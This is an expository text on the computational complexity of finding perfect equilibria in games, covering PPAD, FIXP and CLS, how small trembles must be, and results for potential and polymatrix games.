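In matching pennies with the option to decline, the only perfect equilibrium has both players choosing heads or tails with equal probability. An algorithm for games like this has to find the right probabilities, because no pure strategy profile is a perfect equilibrium. Selten proved that every finite game has a perfect equilibrium, but his proof does not give a fast way to find one.

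### Two players

A two-player game with whole-number payoffs has an equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers short enough to write down in full. Finding one belongs to PPAD, a class that Christos Papadimitriou introduced for problems whose solution is the end of a path.

The problem that defines PPAD concerns an exponentially large set of points joined by one-way links. Each point has at most one link in and at most one link out, and a fast procedure computes both. Given a point with a link out but none in, we must find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path from the first point cannot revisit a point or go on forever. Following this path may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every such network.

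The Lemke–Howson algorithm, from the 1960s, finds a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game by following a path of this kind. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, Hansen and colleagues, 2014) notes that similar algorithms find an exact perfect equilibrium of such games. Finding a perfect equilibrium is therefore also in PPAD, and it is PPAD-complete because every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

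Linear programs can quickly decide whether a two-player game has a pure perfect equilibrium. If the game has none, finding a mixed one may take much longer. Zero-sum games are an exception. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* lists polynomial-time methods for finding their perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria, even when the game is given as a tree.

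### Three or more players

In some three-player games, every Nash equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, which no algorithm can write out in full. One response is to accept any profile from which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching. Finding such a profile is in PPAD, but the profile may be far from any equilibrium. Suppose each player's first action always pays 0.001 more than the second. If everyone chooses the second, nobody can gain more than 0.001 by switching, yet in the only equilibrium everyone chooses the first. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) has another example in which such a profile is far from any equilibrium.

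The other response is to ask for a profile within a given distance δ of an exact equilibrium, where distance is the largest difference between corresponding probabilities. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined two complexity classes for this purpose. FIXP contains problems that ask for a fixed point of a continuous function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. FIXPₐ contains problems that ask for a rational point close to such a fixed point.

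In the same scheme, PPAD corresponds to functions made of linear pieces, according to *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026). The expected payoff from an action is linear in the opponent's probabilities when there are two players, but with three it involves products of the opponents' probabilities.

Etessami and Yannakakis proved that approximating a Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXPₐ-complete. They also showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for this approximation could be used to compare a sum of square roots of whole numbers with a given whole number. Elder (2026) still describes finding a polynomial-time method for that comparison as a long-standing open problem in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*.

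Etessami and colleagues proved that approximating a perfect equilibrium in games with three or more players is FIXPₐ-complete, as is approximating a Nash equilibrium. The two problems are therefore equally hard, even though checking whether a given profile is perfect is NP-hard and checking whether it is a Nash equilibrium is easy.

Their proof starts with a function whose fixed points are equilibria of a perturbed game with minimum probability ε for every action. If a player gives action a probability xₐ and would get an expected payoff of vₐ from it, the new probability is

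max(xₐ + vₐ − t, ε),

where t is the number that makes the player's new probabilities add up to 1. At a fixed point, every action with probability above ε has vₐ = t, and every other action has vₐ ≤ t. Only best replies therefore have more than the minimum probability.

In the two-by-two game, suppose ε is 0.01 and the players intend Down/Right. As before, the row player expects 1.99 from Up and 1.98 from Down. Then t is 1.985, so the function raises Up's probability from 0.01 to 0.015. If they intend Up/Left instead, the function leaves both players' probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01.

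### How small the trembles must be

A fixed point of this function is an equilibrium for one value of ε, whereas a perfect equilibrium is a limit of such equilibria as ε goes to zero. If ε is too large, the fixed point can be far from any perfect equilibrium. Suppose Left is strictly dominant for the column player. Up always pays the row player 0, and Down pays −1 against Left and 1,000 against Right. The only Nash equilibrium is Up/Left. But if ε is 0.01, the column player must play Right with probability 0.01. Down then has an expected payoff of about 9, so the equilibrium of the perturbed game is close to Down/Left. The row player prefers Up only when ε is below 1/1,001.

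For every game and every distance δ, some ε is small enough that all ε-perfect profiles lie within δ of a perfect equilibrium. Otherwise there would be a sequence of ε-perfect profiles, with ε approaching zero, all more than δ away from every perfect equilibrium. Some subsequence would converge, and its limit would be a perfect equilibrium by definition, which is a contradiction.

This argument does not say how small ε must be. To find a bound, Etessami and colleagues wrote the claim as a formula about real numbers and applied general theorems from real algebra. For n players with m pure strategies in total and whole-number payoffs no larger than B in absolute value, it is enough that

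ε ≤ min(δ, 1/B)^(n^(c·m³)),

where c is a constant that does not depend on the game. This bound is doubly exponential: the number of digits in ε is itself exponential in the size of the game. With three players and two actions each, m is 6. Even if c were only 1, the outer exponent would be 3²¹⁶, or about 10¹⁰³, and nobody could write out such an ε.

A short formula can still describe ε. Squaring a number 343 times raises it to the power 2³⁴³, which is more than 3²¹⁶. FIXP allows repeated multiplication, so the function can compute its own ε this way. Etessami and colleagues call the result a "virtual infinitesimal". If ε is small enough that every fixed point lies within δ/2 of a perfect equilibrium, then any point within δ/2 of a fixed point is within δ of a perfect equilibrium, which solves the original problem.

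This settles the complexity of approximating a perfect equilibrium, but it does not justify the common practice of solving a perturbed game with a small ε such as 10⁻⁹. The 2014 paper leaves open whether finding an exact perfect equilibrium is in FIXP.

### Game trees

For game trees, Etessami avoids the huge table of plans by working with the agents at each information set. A player's expected payoff is a sum over the end points of the tree, where each term is the payoff at that end point times the probabilities along the path to it. This sum is short enough to use in a function like the one above.

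He proved that approximating an extensive-form perfect or a quasi-perfect equilibrium is FIXPₐ-complete for three or more players with perfect recall. Approximating these equilibria in a game tree is therefore no harder than approximating a Nash equilibrium of a three-player game given as a payoff table. Without perfect recall, even approximating one player's optimal strategy is NP-hard.

Etessami also considered the relaxed problem of finding, for given δ and ε, a fully mixed profile in which any action whose payoff is more than δ below the best has probability at most ε. This problem is PPAD-complete, but its solutions, like profiles in which no player can gain much by deviating, may be far from any exact equilibrium.

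### Potential games do not avoid tiny trembles

The 2014 bound shows how small ε may need to be, but particular classes of games could allow much larger trembles. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in their paper on equilibrium refinements that mixed equilibria of potential games can also require doubly exponentially small trembles. Potential games had been natural candidates for larger trembles because they have so much structure.

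For every n, there is a potential game with 4n + 1 players and two actions each that has the following property. For every ε between 1/2^(2ⁿ) and ½, the perturbed game with trembles of size ε has an equilibrium at a distance of at least ½ from every Nash equilibrium of the original game. With n = 10, the game has 41 players, and such an equilibrium exists even when the trembles are 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸.

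The construction uses repeated squaring, which turns ½ into ¼, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. These numbers soon become tiny but never reach zero. In the game, the last number in such a chain must equal the smallest value the rules allow. Squaring can produce that value with trembles, because it is then ε, but not without them, because it is then 0.

One number between 0 and 1 describes each player's strategy. The players are x₁, …, xₙ, their copies y₁, …, yₙ, two more groups c₁, …, cₙ and d₁, …, dₙ, and a single player t. The copies are necessary because a potential is linear in each player's own probability, so it can contain the product xᵢyᵢ but not xᵢ². With x₀ = y₀ = ½, the potential is

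Σᵢ [(t − cᵢ)(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁yᵢ₋₁) + (dᵢ − ½)(xᵢ − yᵢ)] − 2xₙ − 2yₙ − 2nt.

In the misleading equilibrium of the perturbed game,

- t and every cᵢ equal ε
- every dᵢ equals ½
- xᵢ and yᵢ both equal 1/2^(2ⁱ), or ε if that is larger.

For n = 3 and ε = 0.01, the chain is ¼, 1/16 and 0.01. Players t, xₙ and yₙ always prefer lower numbers, and they are already at the minimum. The other x and y players are indifferent because t − cᵢ and dᵢ − ½ are both zero. The d players are indifferent because xᵢ = yᵢ. No player cᵢ gains by raising its number, because xᵢ is at least the square of xᵢ₋₁.

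Without trembles, t, xₙ and yₙ are all 0 in any Nash equilibrium. If every dᵢ is strictly between 0 and 1, the d players must be indifferent, so xᵢ = yᵢ throughout. The chain starts at ½ and ends at 0, so some xᵢ is the first to equal 0. This xᵢ is less than xᵢ₋₁², which is positive, so player cᵢ strictly prefers 1. So in every Nash equilibrium, some dᵢ is 0 or 1, or some cᵢ is 1. In either case, that value differs by at least ½ from the corresponding value in the misleading equilibrium.

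In a three-player version, the number of actions grows in proportion to n and the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Etessami and Yannakakis had already shown that, in three-player games, a profile can be far from every Nash equilibrium even when players could gain only a tiny amount by deviating from it. The new construction shows the same for potential games, with a much shorter proof.

The theorem does not show that every equilibrium of the perturbed game is misleading. In a potential game, some perturbed equilibria involve no deliberate randomising, and for these much larger trembles are enough. When every player has one intended action, the gain from switching is a polynomial in ε whose coefficients have polynomial length, so its sign stays fixed once ε is below some threshold with polynomially many digits. If a profile of intended actions is an equilibrium at an ε below this threshold,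 it remains one as ε shrinks, so it is perfect. Tiny trembles are necessary only when players randomise deliberately, because their probabilities can then form long chains of products.

### Games built from two-player interactions

In a polymatrix game, each linked pair of players plays a two-player game, and a player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from these games. Each player uses the same strategy in all of their games. The expected payoff from an action is then linear in the other players' probabilities, so it contains no products of those probabilities, however many players there are.

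Suppose we know which actions have more than their minimum probability in an equilibrium of the perturbed game. Their probabilities solve linear equations that contain ε, so they are ratios of polynomials in ε. Using a general result by Gabriele Farina and Nicola Gatti, Anagnostides and colleagues show that there is a small enough ε with only polynomially many digits. To turn an equilibrium at that ε into an exact perfect equilibrium, we keep the same actions at their minimum and let ε go to zero in the formulas. A two-player game is the simplest polymatrix game, and the threshold of 1/1,001 in the earlier example takes about as many digits to write as the payoffs.

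If the polymatrix game also has a potential, gradient ascent on the perturbed game finds a perfect equilibrium. At each step, all players shift their probabilities in the direction that raises the potential fastest, then move to the nearest strategies that meet the minimum probabilities. The general bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the required precision. ε may be exponentially small, so the ascent may take exponentially many steps, and the result does not give a polynomial-time algorithm.

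It does place the problem in CLS (continuous local search). The task in these problems is to find a point where a continuous improvement rule no longer makes significant progress. John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani proved that CLS contains exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS, the class for local search among finitely many candidates.

Unlike the symbolic best-reply method for finding pure equilibria, gradient ascent needs a numerical value for ε. In Nash's example of instability, suppose both players start with the minimum probability ε on the action that can earn them 1. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies that probability by 3/2. If ε is 0.01, the probability reaches its maximum of 0.99 on the twelfth step. If ε remains a symbol, the probability after T steps is (3/2)ᵀ · ε, which goes to zero with ε for any fixed T, so the limit is the imperfect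 equilibrium.

In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete in polymatrix games where each linked pair of players receives the same payoff from their interaction, even when each player has only two actions. Finding a perfect or proper equilibrium in these games is therefore also CLS-complete.

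Such games always have pure equilibria, but the optimisation problem the proof starts from may have only fractional solutions. The proof therefore constructs a game in which certain players act as controls. If any of them randomises, the equilibrium directly gives a solution to the original problem. Otherwise, their choices give a local optimum on a fine grid, which can be rounded to an exact solution.

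### Exact mixed equilibria in other potential games

Nobody has classified the problem of finding an exact Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, in potential games that are not polymatrix. It belongs to PLS, because a pure equilibrium is a valid answer, and to FIXP, because any Nash equilibrium is a fixed point. It is also at least as hard as every problem in CLS. Anagnostides and colleagues ask whether it is complete for the problems in both FIXP and PLS, and call the relation between those two classes "entirely unexplored". A proof that it is complete would also settle the complexity of perfect and proper equilibria. It is not even known whether the problem is in PPAD, although these games always have a rational equilibrium.

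In polymatrix games where linked players share a payoff, finding a pure perfect equilibrium is PLS-complete, while finding any perfect equilibrium is only CLS-complete. Accepting mixed equilibria therefore makes the problem easier, unless PLS and CLS are the same class. For other potential games, nobody knows whether accepting mixed equilibria helps.
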